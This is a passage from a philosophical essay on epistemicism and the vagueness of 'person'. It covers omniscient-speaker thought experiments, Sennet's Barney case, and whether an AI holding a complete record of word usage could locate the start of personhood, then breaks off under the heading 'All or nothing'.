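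The word "wrong" can still be vague. Suppose it is borderline whether you may amputate a bystander's arm to save five people. One exact property, which Sud calls wrong₁, covers this act, and another, wrong₂, doesn't. He doesn't find it credible that either property is definitely better than the other at making blame rational. So nothing settles which one "wrong" stands for, and this would still be true if everyone started calling the amputation wrong.

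Schoenfield anticipated a reply like this. She argues that if it is unsettled which property plays the role, a perfect language will be vague too, so the vagueness is ontic after all. Sud answers with two invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". We stipulate that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, but we don't say which. A language with these words describes only fundamental things and is vague, but the vagueness doesn't come from the electrons and quarks. He concludes that a language about fundamental things can be vague even if those things aren't.

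Sud acknowledges a drawback of his view. It requires a great many exact moral properties, one for each place where we might draw the line, and a realist has to say either that they are all fundamental or that they hold because of moral facts we haven't discovered yet.

An epistemicist might borrow Sud's theory and add a sharp cutoff. We treat the killing of a person as gravely as the killing of an ordinary adult, so she could say that "person" stands for the property that makes this attitude most rational. But Sud's point about wrong₁ and wrong₂ applies here too. It is hard to believe that a property beginning at stage 500 makes the attitude more rational than one beginning at stage 501. If the two are equally good, something else must determine which one "person" stands for. If the epistemicist says that our use of the word determines this, then "person" is plastic and the anthropologist's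 problem returns.

### Is "person" a moral word?

These arguments treat "person" as a moral word like "permissible", which it is in the sense adopted here. But people also use "person" in other senses. To test how moral a given sense is, we can ask whether it would be absurd to answer the question by consulting the anthropologist's folders.

We could find out whether a company is a person in the legal sense by studying how courts and legislators use the word, because lawyers made the category and can change it. Much the same is true of Locke's psychological sense. If two communities require slightly different amounts of reason and self-awareness for someone to count as a person in that sense, it seems right to say that their words mean slightly different things. Williamson's explanation of our ignorance of the exact threshold would then work as well as it does for "bald".

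But in Locke's sense, "person" doesn't tell us how to treat anyone. If we learned that a child becomes a person in this sense on a certain day, we would still have to ask whether killing her the day before would have been less wrong. Schoenfield's argument applies to the word "wrong" in that question. So reading "person" as descriptive saves Williamson's explanation, but the boundary it explains is not the one people care about when they argue about embryos.

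Sud lists "being conscious" as well as "being a person" among the expressions that seem not to shift with use, although we can construct a sorites series for them. "Being conscious" isn't a moral expression, so if he is right about it, a word can be rigid because of the kind of thing it describes. In that case, an epistemicist can't make "person" plastic just by defining it in terms of consciousness.

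A realist could take an intermediate view on which moral status comes in degrees that are part of the basic structure of the world, and we use "person" loosely for beings whose status is close enough to an ordinary adult's. How close they must be might depend on how we talk, just as how we talk helps settle who counts as "tall". The anthropologist could then tell a couple where "person" begins without answering any moral question, because what matters morally is how much status the fetus has, and no survey measures that. This is probably the best way for a realist to accommodate Williamson's theory of "person". It still doesn't help the couple if they have to decide whether to end the pregnancy, because they need to know whether that is permissible, and "permissible" is the word Schoenfield began with.

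## A speaker who knows everything about usage: could she know the boundary?

Cheryl and her partner could answer their question from survey data only because Schoenfield imagined them as experts at working out meanings from use. No real person is that good at it, but philosophers have asked what someone would say if she knew every fact about how people use a word, and they have used the answer both for and against epistemicism.

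### Asking omniscient speakers about a heap

In *Vagueness*, Williamson imagines taking a heap apart grain by grain and asking a group of speakers, after each removal, whether a heap is left. The speakers want to help and know everything, including how people use "heap". Opponents who think vagueness isn't ignorance should expect these speakers to be no better than we are at finding the last heap.

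Each speaker starts by saying "yes" and eventually stops. If the rules for "heap" leave her some freedom in the middle, different speakers might stop at different grains. So Williamson tells them to use any freedom conservatively, which Dorr explains as saying "yes" only when it is mandatory to apply the word. Speakers who know everything and follow this instruction should all stop at the same grain. According to Paganini's *God's silence* (2010), Williamson concludes that there is a boundary in the series and that any omniscient being knows it.

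If speakers have some freedom in applying "heap", this boundary marks the point where the word stops being compulsory, and people may still apply it to something slightly smaller. Only an epistemicist, who thinks there is no such freedom, will take the boundary to be the last heap. So the argument could show at most that Williamson's opponents also have a sharp line somewhere.

It may not even show that. Dorr considers a simpler case, in which we show several helpful omniscient speakers the same borderline heap and tell them to say "yes" if and only if it is a heap. If they all obey, either all of them say "yes" or none do. But if it is indeterminate whether the thing is a heap, a speaker who clearly says "yes" or clearly says nothing has neither clearly obeyed nor clearly disobeyed. She could mumble, so that it was unclear whether she had said "yes", but this unclarity would have no connection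 with the unclarity about the heap. Since nobody can definitely carry out the instruction, Dorr sees no reason to expect the speakers to react in the same way.

Suppose we define a "co-operative" speaker as one who acts as if her only desire were to say "yes" exactly when the thing is a heap. An omniscient speaker would surely manage this, so all omniscient co-operative speakers would agree, but it would be indeterminate which speakers were co-operative. Dorr thinks it makes no important difference if we ask instead when "heap" is mandatory, presumably because that can be indeterminate too.

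### A God whose "yes" fades

Hawthorne (2005), in *Vagueness and the mind of God*, asks what a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker to say about a sorites series. Paganini explains his answer using a row of women whose heights decrease in tiny steps from 2 metres to 1 metre. Somebody points to each woman in turn and asks God, "Is this woman tall?"

On Hawthorne's definition, an omniscient being believes and knows exactly those things that are definitely so. So if a woman is a borderline case of tallness, an omniscient God believes neither that she is tall nor that she isn't. Hawthorne also thinks that a co-operative God would say "yes" of a woman who is tall and would not say it of one who isn't. He infers that, definitely, God says "yes" if and only if the woman is tall.

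This rule supplies the connection Dorr could not find in the mumbler case. Whenever it is indeterminate whether the woman is tall, it must also be indeterminate whether God has said "yes". So his "yes" changes gradually along the row until it is definitely no longer a "yes". Hawthorne takes this to show that God finds no boundary because none exists.

Paganini objects that a helpful God wouldn't talk like this. Suppose Annie is definitely a borderline case of "tall". God knows this, so the most informative thing he can say is that she is borderline, which is definitely not a "yes", or even a faded one. We might therefore tell God to say "yes" for each woman who is definitely tall, and to say what kind of borderline case each of the others is, including borderline cases of "definitely tall" and so on.

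But the row must also contain somebody like Mary, about whom nothing of this sort is definitely true. Otherwise the women would fall into exact groups with sharp lines between them. We would like to tell God to keep silent when he reaches Mary, but to do so we would have to say what kind of case she is, and nothing we could say would be definitely true. Paganini concludes that God can't be co-operative along the whole row, so his behaviour is no evidence for or against supervaluationism. She admits the drawback that supervaluationists can't positively define what it is for a word to lack boundaries.

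An epistemicist may answer that God has to do something when he reaches Mary, and that there must be a first woman for whom he doesn't clearly say "yes". But Williamson's argument requires all omniscient speakers to stop at the same woman, and we can't assume they would without a rule to follow. Their silence also wouldn't reveal what they knew. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, a speaker may decline to say whether a glass is pretty full because she expects either answer to mislead.

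So these thought experiments don't establish that there is a boundary. But if there is one, an omniscient speaker would know where it is, which is a difficulty for Williamson's account of why the rest of us don't.

### Barney and Jessica

Sennet (2012), in *Semantic plasticity and epistemicism*, supposes that "rich" has a sharp cutoff at $40,000 in some community. One of the speakers, Barney, knows every use of the word and how those uses determine what it applies to. He wants the cutoff to stay where it is, so whenever a remark would move it slightly, he makes sure another remark moves it back. Nobody else knows about this. Jessica believes, correctly, that the cutoff is $40,000.

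Jessica doesn't know the cutoff for "rich". She and her neighbours hesitate over the word just as we do, and she could only have guessed the figure. Williamson usually explains such ignorance by saying that the cutoff could easily have been elsewhere, but Barney's scheme rules that out here. If something other than this plasticity explains her ignorance, it may also explain ours.

Sennet ignores inflation in the story, and he admits that Barney would probably have to stabilise "poor" and "wealthy" as well, but neither detail affects the problem. Domosławski states the problem as a conflict between three claims: that "rich" is vague in this community, that it isn't plastic there, and that every vague word is plastic. He describes four ways an epistemicist could respond.

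She could insist that "rich" is plastic after all. Barney might have chosen a different figure or abandoned his scheme, and nothing Jessica knows rules this out. If these possibilities are close enough to count, her belief could easily have been false. But Williamson says we can't specify which cases are close without relying on our judgements about knowledge, and Sennet complains that a circular explanation doesn't explain much. Williamson replies that his account is meant to reveal structural facts, such as that someone can know a thing without knowing that she knows it. He agrees that anyone who used it to decide hard cases would probably get some wrong. Jessica's case is a hard one, so this response leaves it unclear, at best, whether epistemicists have a problem.

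She could blame Jessica's method. Jessica could easily have guessed $40,001 in the same way, so her belief isn't knowledge, even though the cutoff was never going to move. Domosławski traces both kinds of error to our inability to distinguish between very similar meanings. Because of it, we won't notice when a cutoff moves, and we will also tend to misplace one that stays still. Barney protects Jessica only from the first error.

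The drawback is that plasticity now explains only part of our ignorance. "Definitely" also becomes harder to define, since the definition would have to cover other things that someone could easily have believed by the same method, as well as other meanings that the sentence could easily have had. And bad methods produce all kinds of ignorance, including about how many hairs Caesar had, so the epistemicist still has to say what is special about vagueness. It isn't enough to say that the ignorance concerns language. If I have two red balls and secretly name the left one "Phil", you don't know which ball "Phil" refers to, but the name isn't vague. The epistemicist would have to add that in vagueness the possible meanings are too alike for speakers to tell apart.

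She could instead say there is nothing to explain, since ignorance is our natural state and nobody has given a reason to expect Jessica to know. Domosławski thinks this reply is less effective, because critics want to know why nobody can find these supposed boundaries.

Another response is to change the theory of knowledge. Suppose Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, while a friendly demon adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs couldn't easily be false, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature. Some philosophers explain this by saying that a belief is knowledge only if it is true in all the relevantly close cases at least as normal as the actual one. Cases where nobody secretly controls the heating are at least as normal as Temp's, and in some of them he is wrong. Similarly, communities without a Barney are at least as normal as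 Jessica's, and in some of them the cutoff for "rich" is different. On this view "rich" is still disposed to shift, just as a porcelain vase is still fragile when a local god protects it.

Sennet isn't persuaded by the vase example. If he owned some of the vases and wanted to sell them, he says, he would bounce them around in front of customers and advertise that they weren't fragile. He also points out that the story doesn't need Barney. Whenever one person's remark would move the cutoff, someone else could happen to make a remark that moves it back, without anyone planning it. Domosławski answers that a community that happened to hold the cutoff at $40,001 would be just as normal, so Jessica still doesn't know.

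This response gives up the safety condition, on which Williamson built his theory. Some theories of normality also imply that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. An epistemicist who adopted one of these would lose her explanation of why the borderline region has no clear edges. Domosławski thinks the approach could handle the puzzle but needs much more work, and he isn't convinced by it himself.

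Finally, the epistemicist could deny that "rich" is vague in Barney's community. People there reasonably take it to be vague, because words that seem vague usually are, but they are mistaken, as we are about "heap" if Hart is right. Domosławski supports this by considering what would happen if Barney confessed. If he announced the figure, everyone could know the cutoff. If he announced only that he was keeping the cutoff at some fixed point, people would presumably stop regarding "rich" as vague and think it had a hidden boundary. Their ignorance would then resemble yours about "Phil", since somebody has made a decision they haven't heard about.

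Domosławski recommends this answer to epistemicists who want to keep the safety condition and to explain all ignorance due to vagueness by plasticity. But it means that a whole community can be wrong about whether its words are vague. If Barney stabilised every word, nothing in the language would be vague, although people would hesitate and disagree exactly as we do. Domosławski compares this to an evil demon making our normally reliable ways of forming beliefs go wrong. Sennet doubts that our margins for error about "rich" would disappear if a "semantic God" like Barney suddenly took charge of our language. This is a strong objection, because it would be odd if a man with $40,000 stopped being a borderline case because of something that made no difference to him, his money or anyone's ability to classify him.

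Attributing the ignorance to the method seems to be the best of the four answers, because it explains Jessica's ignorance and ours in the same basic way and requires no new theory of knowledge.

### What Barney knows

Barney himself knows that the cutoff is $40,000. If he abandoned his scheme and the cutoff began to drift, he would still know where it was, because he detects every use and knows what effect each one has. He could also tell other people. Sennet allows that an omniscient being could tell us what amount of money divides the rich from the poor, and that plasticity wouldn't then stop us from knowing. He suggests that Williamson's explanation should cover only methods for which plasticity could make a difference, but he isn't sure how to specify those methods.

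When an epistemicist says that nobody can know where "rich" or "person" begins, she should mean nobody with powers like ours who has to work it out unaided. The publisher's description of Williamson's *Vagueness* makes the claim about us, stating that a single grain separates a heap from a non-heap but "we can never know" which one. This is consistent with his argument about omniscient speakers. We need a margin for error because we can't detect small differences in use, and a speaker who detected all of them wouldn't need one.

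Williamson accepts a similar possibility near the end of his reply to Yli-Vakkuri, though his example is stranger than Barney. The puzzling sentence, "if people use the word in that way, then stage 510 is a person", contains a precise description of actual use. An ordinary believer doesn't know it because she could easily have believed a similar false one. But if some creatures were wired to believe this sentence and none of the similar ones, Williamson allows that their belief may "bizarrely constitute knowledge". If they also knew that people use the word in that way, they could infer that stage 510 is a person, so it would presumably not be a borderline case for them.

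It could still be one for us. Williamson points out that the creatures use the word differently from us, so a description that was correct for them would be incorrect for us. If they told us that stage 510 was a person, we might be unable to tell whether they meant exactly what we mean. Jessica wouldn't have this difficulty with Barney, because he belongs to her community and would be using the word they share.

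Williamson makes the suggestion cautiously and says it raises complex questions that he can't deal with there. Still, it implies that a case is borderline only for particular speakers. Merricks drew attention to this consequence, and Sennet notes a related tension. Margins for error vary from person to person, as with eyesight, but vagueness seems to belong to a word in a whole community. The epistemicist could say that a word is vague in a community if its ordinary speakers are ignorant in the relevant way, even if one exceptional member isn't.

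### If nobody could know, even in principle

Sorensen's view rules out a speaker like Barney. In the terms he uses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a case that Barney can settle and we can't is only a relative borderline case. Vagueness involves absolute borderline cases, which no method could settle. He traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that vague statements are intrinsically uncertain because the speaker's habits of language are indeterminate, not because the interpreter is ignorant.

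Peirce's explanation suggests that there is no answer to find, but Sorensen, as an epistemicist, thinks there is one. On his view, it is true that the cutoff for "rich" is a particular amount, but nothing makes it true. Barney could therefore know every use of the word and still be unable to work out the cutoff. It is hard to see how he could stabilise it either, since his scheme depends on knowing which remarks would move it and by how much. And if omniscience means knowing every truth, and some truths are unknowable in principle, there couldn't be any omniscient speakers for Williamson to question.

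Williamson's version offers more hope of learning where "person" begins, since a being with far greater powers might be able to tell us. But it depends on his claim that use determines a cutoff, and Wright objected that nobody has explained how use could do this. If use doesn't determine a cutoff, there is none for Barney to know.

### An ideal psychologist and a red curtain

Knowing everything about a mind is different from knowing everything about a word, and a puzzle about borderline mental states shows why this matters. Robert Williams (2025) adapts the puzzle from Wright in *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*. Williams is writing a blog post while neglecting more urgent work, and he isn't sure whether he is procrastinating. It is tempting to think both that a psychologist in ideal conditions could know and that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. These thoughts conflict if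 it is borderline whether he is procrastinating and such a psychologist is observing him.

1. Because the case is borderline, she can't know that he is procrastinating, and she can't know that he isn't.
2. If he were procrastinating, she could know that he was. So he isn't procrastinating.
3. If he weren't procrastinating, she could know that he wasn't. So it is not the case that he isn't procrastinating.

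Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other. We might reject line 3 because the absence of a mental state can be harder to detect than its presence. But line 2 still implies that, in ideal conditions, every borderline case of procrastinating is a case of not procrastinating. Anyone who knew that the conditions were ideal and that Williams's case was borderline could work out that he wasn't procrastinating, although the right attitude to a borderline case seems to be uncertainty.

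One might object that ideal conditions are so rare that nobody could know she was in them. Williams replies with the example of whether his curtains look red to him right now. This can be borderline too, but he is sober, the light is good and he has plenty of time. These ordinary conditions seem to be all he needs to judge how the curtains look to him.

Wright gives up the principle that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case. We form tentative opinions about such cases and tolerate people who form the opposite ones, and we are in no position to say that these opinions aren't knowledge. Williams answers that the puzzle returns if we ask about *confident* knowledge, such as his knowledge, as he types, that he has hands. Borderline cases seem to rule out confident knowledge. He suggests we may have to conclude that even an omniscient deity couldn't always know confidently that the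 curtains look red to him when they do.

An epistemicist of Williamson's kind can avoid this conclusion by asking what the psychologist knows. If she knows everything about Williams's mind but tracks the use of "procrastinating" no better than we do, he may be procrastinating without her being able to know it. If she also has Barney's knowledge of the word, she can know the answer, and the case isn't borderline for her. Neither case involves a contradiction. An omniscient deity would be in Barney's position, and could know confidently whether the curtains look red to Williams. Sorensen can't give this reply, because he thinks nobody could know.

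Williamson's followers still have to say that Williams, in perfectly good conditions, may not know whether his own curtains look red to him, though nobody seems better placed to judge. He may be fully aware of how they look and still not know whether "looks red" applies to a look of that kind. The same could happen with a mental state that moral status might depend on. A creature with a very faint sensation could be fully aware of what it felt, learn our language, and still be unable to tell us whether the sensation was pain.

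## An AI with a complete record of how people use "person"

No real speaker will ever be omniscient, as Barney is, but an AI could come to know far more than we do about how people talk. Suppose an AI had a transcript of every conversation, book and message in which anybody has used the word "person", and could predict quite accurately what each living speaker would say about any of the 1,000 stages, though it occasionally missed a remark or made a wrong prediction. Could it work out where personhood begins?

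According to *Locating Vagueness*, Williamson's explanation of our ignorance has two parts. We can never know the full details of how people use a word, and we can never know exactly how the things it applies to depend on that use and on the relevant facts outside language. The embryo's records already contain those outside facts, and the AI has nearly all the details of use. It still needs the rule for getting from that use and those facts to a cutoff for what "person" applies to.

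### What people would say

For Domosławski, use includes both what people say and what they are disposed to say. Dispositions matter because hardly anybody has ever said anything about a fetus at exactly stage 500, but they are harder to record. The same woman may say "yes, it's a person" on Monday and "no" on Friday, or change her answer after seeing a scan, so the AI needs to know what she would say in each situation.

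Language models, which developers train to predict text, are the closest things we have to this AI, and researchers have begun to test how they handle vague words. *VAQUUM* (2025) pairs pictures of objects with people's judgements of descriptions that use vague terms such as "a few" or "many". Models that take both images and text partly matched these judgements, but how closely depended on how the researchers questioned them. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) measured the numbers that one model, Claude Haiku, attached to ten vague words of degree, and the model compressed the scale. The author has not yet given people the same task, so we can't tell whether this is a quirk of the model or a fact about English.

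Models also match individual people least well where people are divided. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and human annotators sorted texts into categories. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, the models' average agreement with a person whose answers the researchers had held back was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. This gap needn't come from a flaw in the models, since no single answer can match people who disagree. Our AI would do better to predict the split, for example that half of all speakers would call stage 500 a person.

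It would also have to predict when people refuse both answers. If some patients improved on a drug and others didn't, adults tend to treat "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" as neither true nor false. *Neither True nor False* (2026) found that models given no worked examples did so in only about 5% of cases on average, and the best, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. These sentences aren't vague in the way "person" is, and stronger models may do better. But hesitation is a large part of how we use a vague word, and an AI with the same tendency would record a "no" for many people who hesitated.

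### One record and many rules

Suppose the AI overcomes these problems and its record is as good as it could be. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the share of speakers who would call a stage a person rises by half a percentage point per stage, from 0% at stage 400 to 100% at stage 600. The share is then 50% at stage 500.

The change along this line is gradual throughout. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* describes the same kind of gradual change in its invented language of hoots and yelps. When the companion hears a hoot, he becomes more confident that the tree has a lot of fruit, but he never finds any exact number much more or less likely than the next one up. So the AI wouldn't find a jump by recording what people infer from the word "person", either.

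To get a cutoff, the AI needs a rule for when a word applies. Perhaps a word applies to a thing when at least half of all speakers would apply it, in which case "person" starts at stage 500. If the right rule requires more than half, it starts at 501, and if 55%, at 510. Any requirement from 40% to 60% puts the cutoff somewhere from 480 to 520, which is consistent with every verdict about the series that Ruth could know. The AI can't choose between these rules by collecting more answers, because they make the same predictions about what people will say and differ only over when people are right.

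We can't test a rule on words whose cutoffs we already know, such as "heavy goods vehicle", "gold" or (if Hart is right) "heap". We know those cutoffs because legislators drew them or because they are natural boundaries, so they can't show how use fixes a cutoff when nothing else does. Testing the rule on "bald" or "person" would require knowing their cutoffs, which nobody does. Wright says that epistemicists must explain why "we lack any clear conception of what it would be to locate" such cutoffs. We know what it would be to count a man's hairs or to ask every speaker of English a question, but we have no similar idea of what could favour a cutoff of 500 hairs over one of 510.

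Perhaps the AI could look for the best overall theory of the language. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) develops interpretationism, the view that the best semantic theory fixes the facts about meaning. If good theories are simple as well as faithful to use, then "at least half" looks better than "at least 55%", but "more than half" is just as simple. Williamson's default of falsehood seems to favour "more than half", since under that default the word doesn't apply in evenly balanced cases, but this holds only if everyone's usage should count equally in measuring balance. A theory that gives more weight to doctors, or to people who have thought hard about the question, might be better still. The AI would have to know how much each of these virtues counts, and the transcripts don't contain that information.

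Some simple logic from Williamson's reply to Yli-Vakkuri supports the same point without any assumptions about majorities. Call the complete record R, and take the conditional "if R, then stage 510 is a person". Suppose that R is definite, since it contains only precise facts about who says what. If the conditional is definite too, then "stage 510 is a person" follows from two definite truths and is itself definite. Conversely, if "stage 510 is a person" is definite, so is the conditional. The conditional is therefore borderline exactly when "stage 510 is a person" is. This argument relies on the principle that what definitely follows from definite truths is definite, which Magidor, as we saw, rejects. If the argument is right, reading the whole record wouldn't help a speaker like Ruth.

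The AI might do better than Ruth if it is like Williamson's wired creatures, whose beliefs may be knowledge. Suppose that "at least half" is the right rule and that the AI's developers have built it in, so that the AI couldn't easily use any other. But the developers could easily have built in 55%, and they had no better reason for one figure than for the other. If their choice is part of the AI's method, the AI's belief about the cutoff is only their lucky guess. Williamson doesn't say how far back a method goes, so he leaves open whether their choice counts.

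### Treating the cutoff as an unknown quantity

Engineers often handle an unknown quantity by giving it a range of possible values and using data to narrow the range. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, connect this habit with epistemicism. They match three theories of the vagueness of words like "safe" with three ways of building AI systems. Epistemicists, they write, think that every property has a sharp boundary, which implies that more information may help to reveal where the boundary is "or could be drawn". They match this view with preference learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. Their example is Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what these are, and learns about them from human behaviour.

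Their description fits someone who believes in a cutoff and expects to find it, but not Williamson, who thinks that information about a borderline case won't tell ordinary speakers whether the word applies. Information about use could help, since a speaker who noticed more of it would need a smaller margin for error, but she would still need the rule. The phrase "or could be drawn" also conflates finding a boundary with making one, and an epistemicist has to distinguish the two.

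Dobbe and colleagues object to preference learning because human behaviour can be hard to observe. Signals may be sparse, or the observation may amount to surveillance. Our AI has a complete record, but it still can't learn the cutoff, because any learner has to assume something about how people's answers depend on the quantity it wants to know. Suppose one AI assumes that speakers divide evenly at the cutoff, and another that 55% of them say "person" there. If each asks 10,000 people per stage, it will typically estimate each share to within about half a percentage point, which corresponds to one stage in our series. With a million people per stage, the error would shrink to a tenth of a stage. As the answers come in, the first AI becomes more and more certain that the cutoff is 500, and the second that it is 510.

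A more careful AI could start by giving each assumption a probability of one half, but it would finish with the same probabilities because both assumptions fit every answer equally well. So treating the cutoff as an unknown quantity works only if we already know how the data bear on it.

Dobbe and colleagues also connect epistemicism with the idea that, of any two options we can compare, either one is better or they are equally good. This doesn't follow, because an epistemicist thinks only that each of the claims "a week in the hills is better than a week by the sea", "a week by the sea is better" and "they are equally good" is either true or false, and all three could be false.

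They distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn the features of its environment that bear on how it should behave, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus for it to learn. They think many questions about AI systems are indeterminate, and that developers need to settle them by deliberating with the people the systems affect. If "person" is indeterminate in this way, there is no cutoff for the AI to find. The argument about rules doesn't show that "person" is indeterminate, only that the AI couldn't tell from its record, which would be the same whether or not there was a cutoff.

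### From forty stages to four

Suppose that somebody has solved the problem of the rule, so that the AI knows how use determines the cutoff. Its only remaining weakness is that it sometimes misses small shifts in use. The cutoff is still 500. Ruth's margin of 20 stages left 40 that she couldn't classify, but the AI would notice any shift that moved the cutoff by more than 2.

For all the AI can tell, then, the cutoff could be anywhere from 498 to 502. Wherever it falls in that range, stage 502 is a person and stage 497 isn't. The AI can't know how to classify the four stages in between, although 498 and 499 aren't persons and 500 and 501 are. These stages cover about 32 hours of the pregnancy, compared with 13 days for Ruth. The AI can know the answer for the other 36 stages that Ruth couldn't classify.

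The AI can't know exactly which four stages it can't classify, though. If the cutoff had been 502, those stages would have been 500 to 503, and if it had been 498, they would have been 496 to 499. The AI can know that stage 502 is a person, but it can't know that it knows a stage is a person until stage 504. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we are slow to notice such borderline cases of borderline cases because we are supposed to assert only what we know, and so we talk about the clear cases of twilight. An AI that followed this norm would tell us that stage 502 was a person, but not that it was the first stage the AI could be sure of.

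To reduce the four unknowable stages to zero, the AI would have to notice every shift in use that moved the cutoff by even one stage, and apply the rule without mistakes. Even then it would have settled only our series, where the records near the cutoff are about eight hours apart. Suppose that the shifts it misses can move the cutoff by up to an hour either way. It will usually be able to classify all of our 1,000 stages, but in a series with a record for every minute, about 120 stages will be unknowable. An AI that could settle every possible series would have to be like Barney and miss nothing relevant.

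If we take the rule away again, the AI keeps much less of this knowledge than one might think. Suppose everyone starts calling a fetus a person three stages earlier than before. Under every rule about majorities, the cutoff also moves three stages earlier, so the AI can know how far the cutoff has moved without knowing where it is.

Some shifts are less uniform. Suppose that only the speakers who used to start at stage 510 change their minds, and now start at 512. This moves the cutoff if the right rule requires 55%, but not if it requires half. Domosławski says that speakers who could tell which remarks shift a word's reference would, it seems, be in a position to know its boundary. The example suggests that this is because only someone who already had the rule could tell which remarks those were.

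### An AI that joins the conversation

If the AI also uses the word "person" itself, we can ask whether it means what we mean. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that language models lack the intentions that give words like "tall" a definite meaning in a particular use. When Sita says that Malik, a five-year-old of 130 centimetres, is quite tall, she means tall for his age, and her intention makes that the correct interpretation. If a model has no such intention, nothing determines what it has said, unless its words get their meaning from what the user wrote.

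That exception seems to cover our case, because we would be asking the questions. The AI could also avoid the problem by talking about our word instead of using its own. It could say that "person", as English speakers now use it, first applies at stage 500. Williamson's doubt about whether his wired creatures mean what we do wouldn't arise, because the AI's record describes our use. The AI would still have to mean what we mean by "applies", but that seems easier to arrange.

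A more serious problem is that the AI's remarks about "person" may shift the word's boundary. Domosławski defends the conjecture that even the tiniest changes in usage slightly shift meaning, on the grounds that any large change is made up of small ones. If the conjecture is right, each speaker has a little influence on where the boundary lies, and an AI that talks to millions of people could have a lot.

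Suppose that the right rule is "at least half", and that the AI comes to supply a tenth of all uses of the word. Human speakers carry on as before, but the AI calls only stages from 510 onwards a person. At stage 509, human speakers apply the word 54.5% of the time, which comes to about 49% of all uses, so the word doesn't apply. At stage 510, the human share is 49.5% and the AI adds 10%, so the word does apply. The AI has therefore moved the cutoff from 500 to 510, and it could have set it at any stage from 489 to 512 in the same way.

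So if the AI announced a cutoff and we checked the record a year later, we would find that it was right, but we would have found the same if it had announced a different one, so the check doesn't show whether the AI discovered the cutoff or created it. A better test is whether "person" would have started to apply at a different stage if the AI had named that stage instead. If so, the AI created the cutoff. Barney's confession reveals a cutoff that already existed, because he had been holding "rich" at $40,000 before he said anything.

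The AI could pass it too, by dating its claim. "As people used the word on 1 March, it first applied at stage 500" is about the past, so nothing anyone says afterwards can make it true. But people who ask where personhood begins may not care much how the word was used on that date. If doctors and courts then adopted 500 as a definition, they would be stipulating a boundary, even if it matched the old one. Their stipulation might not last. Domosławski notes that a word can drift away from a forgotten definition once its meaning starts to vary with use again.

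All of this assumes that the boundary of "person" depends on how people talk. If it doesn't, as Schoenfield thinks moral realists should say, then the AI's announcement can't move the boundary. The transcripts would then record only what people believe about persons, and the AI would have to do moral philosophy as everyone else does.

### Taking the AI's word for it

We learn most things from people who know more than we do, usually without being able to check. A passenger who hears the pilot announce the plane's altitude knows the altitude, though she couldn't have measured it herself. If the AI knows that stage 505 is a person and tells Ruth, it seems that she can know it too. Semantic plasticity no longer prevents this, since if use had shifted enough to put the cutoff at 507, the AI would have noticed and told her something else. With its help, she could reduce her 40 unknowable stages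 to not many more than four.

But suppose a different company sells a second AI with the same complete record and the 55% rule. It tells its users that stage 505 is not a person. Ruth happened to buy the AI with the right rule. She could choose between two weather forecasters by comparing their past forecasts with the weather, but she can't choose between these AIs by their past success, because they agree about every stage that anyone can check. Her belief is true, but she could easily have bought the other AI and believed the opposite, so by Williamson's standard she doesn't know that stage 505 is a person.

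An epistemicist could reply that this is only an accident of the market. If there were just one AI, and its makers had good grounds for their rule, its users could learn from it as passengers learn from pilots. That seems right, but the transcripts couldn't provide those grounds. The makers would need a theory of how use determines meaning, and a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on already knowing some of the cutoffs. If they had both, they could publish them, and anyone with enough survey data could work out roughly where "person" begins without asking the AI.

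## Two beings one step apart: can so small a difference decide who has full rights?

Two women are about 24 weeks pregnant. One fetus is at stage 499 of our series, and the other, conceived eight hours earlier, is at stage 500. If epistemicists are right and the cutoff for "person" is stage 500, the older fetus has the full moral status of an adult and the younger one doesn't. Nobody examining them would find anything to justify treating them so differently, even if we somehow knew the cutoff.

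Some critics conclude that there can't be a sharp boundary, because a trivial difference between two beings can't make such a large moral difference. Others object that if nobody can detect a supposed duty, it can't guide anybody and so isn't a duty.

### A machine that starts to feel

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, press the point about proportion with machines instead of embryos. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that someone is a full and equal citizen if she has two "moral powers", a sense of justice and the capacity to form her own idea of a good life. They argue that a machine without feelings could have both, although they think no present system does. Many people would add that a person must also be able to feel.

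Suppose a machine has both powers but feels nothing. An upgrade gives it as much feeling as a shrimp has and changes nothing else. If only beings that can feel are persons, the machine had no moral standing before the upgrade and has the same standing as every human citizen after it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find this wildly disproportionate. They think that whatever gives a being its moral status should be as substantial as the status itself.

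This argument doesn't depend on vagueness, since the start of feeling may be a natural boundary. So an epistemicist can't answer the complaint about proportion just by finding a natural boundary for "person". If the embryo became a person at its first faint moment of consciousness, we could still ask why something so slight should matter so much. Someone who thinks that persons must be able to feel could answer that the upgrade, besides adding a little feeling, makes the machine's plans belong to someone for the first time. Whether this is convincing depends on whether plans can belong to a being that experiences nothing, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think they can.

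We could require more feeling than a shrimp has, but then a machine with both moral powers and about as much feeling as a dolphin might fall just short of the required level and have no claim to a citizen's rights. The same problem arises wherever we set that level.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also need a threshold, because the moral powers come in degrees. They follow Rawls, who compared having the powers to being inside a circle. Some points are nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Similarly, people with a keener sense of justice don't have a higher status than anyone else who has enough of it to cooperate on fair terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think this threshold is principled, unlike a threshold for feeling, because it concerns the property that justifies the status.

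This explains why we should look for the boundary among the moral powers, but not why a single step across it should matter. Suppose engineers gradually improve a machine's sense of justice over a thousand versions, none of which feels anything. According to epistemicism, one version is the first with a good enough sense of justice. The version before it cooperates almost exactly as well, yet presumably has no more moral standing than a chair. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that their threshold has hard cases, but say we can at least understand the verdicts in terms of what the status is for. That is true of versions far from the threshold, but it doesn't explain why two neighbouring versions should differ so much in status.

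### All or nothing

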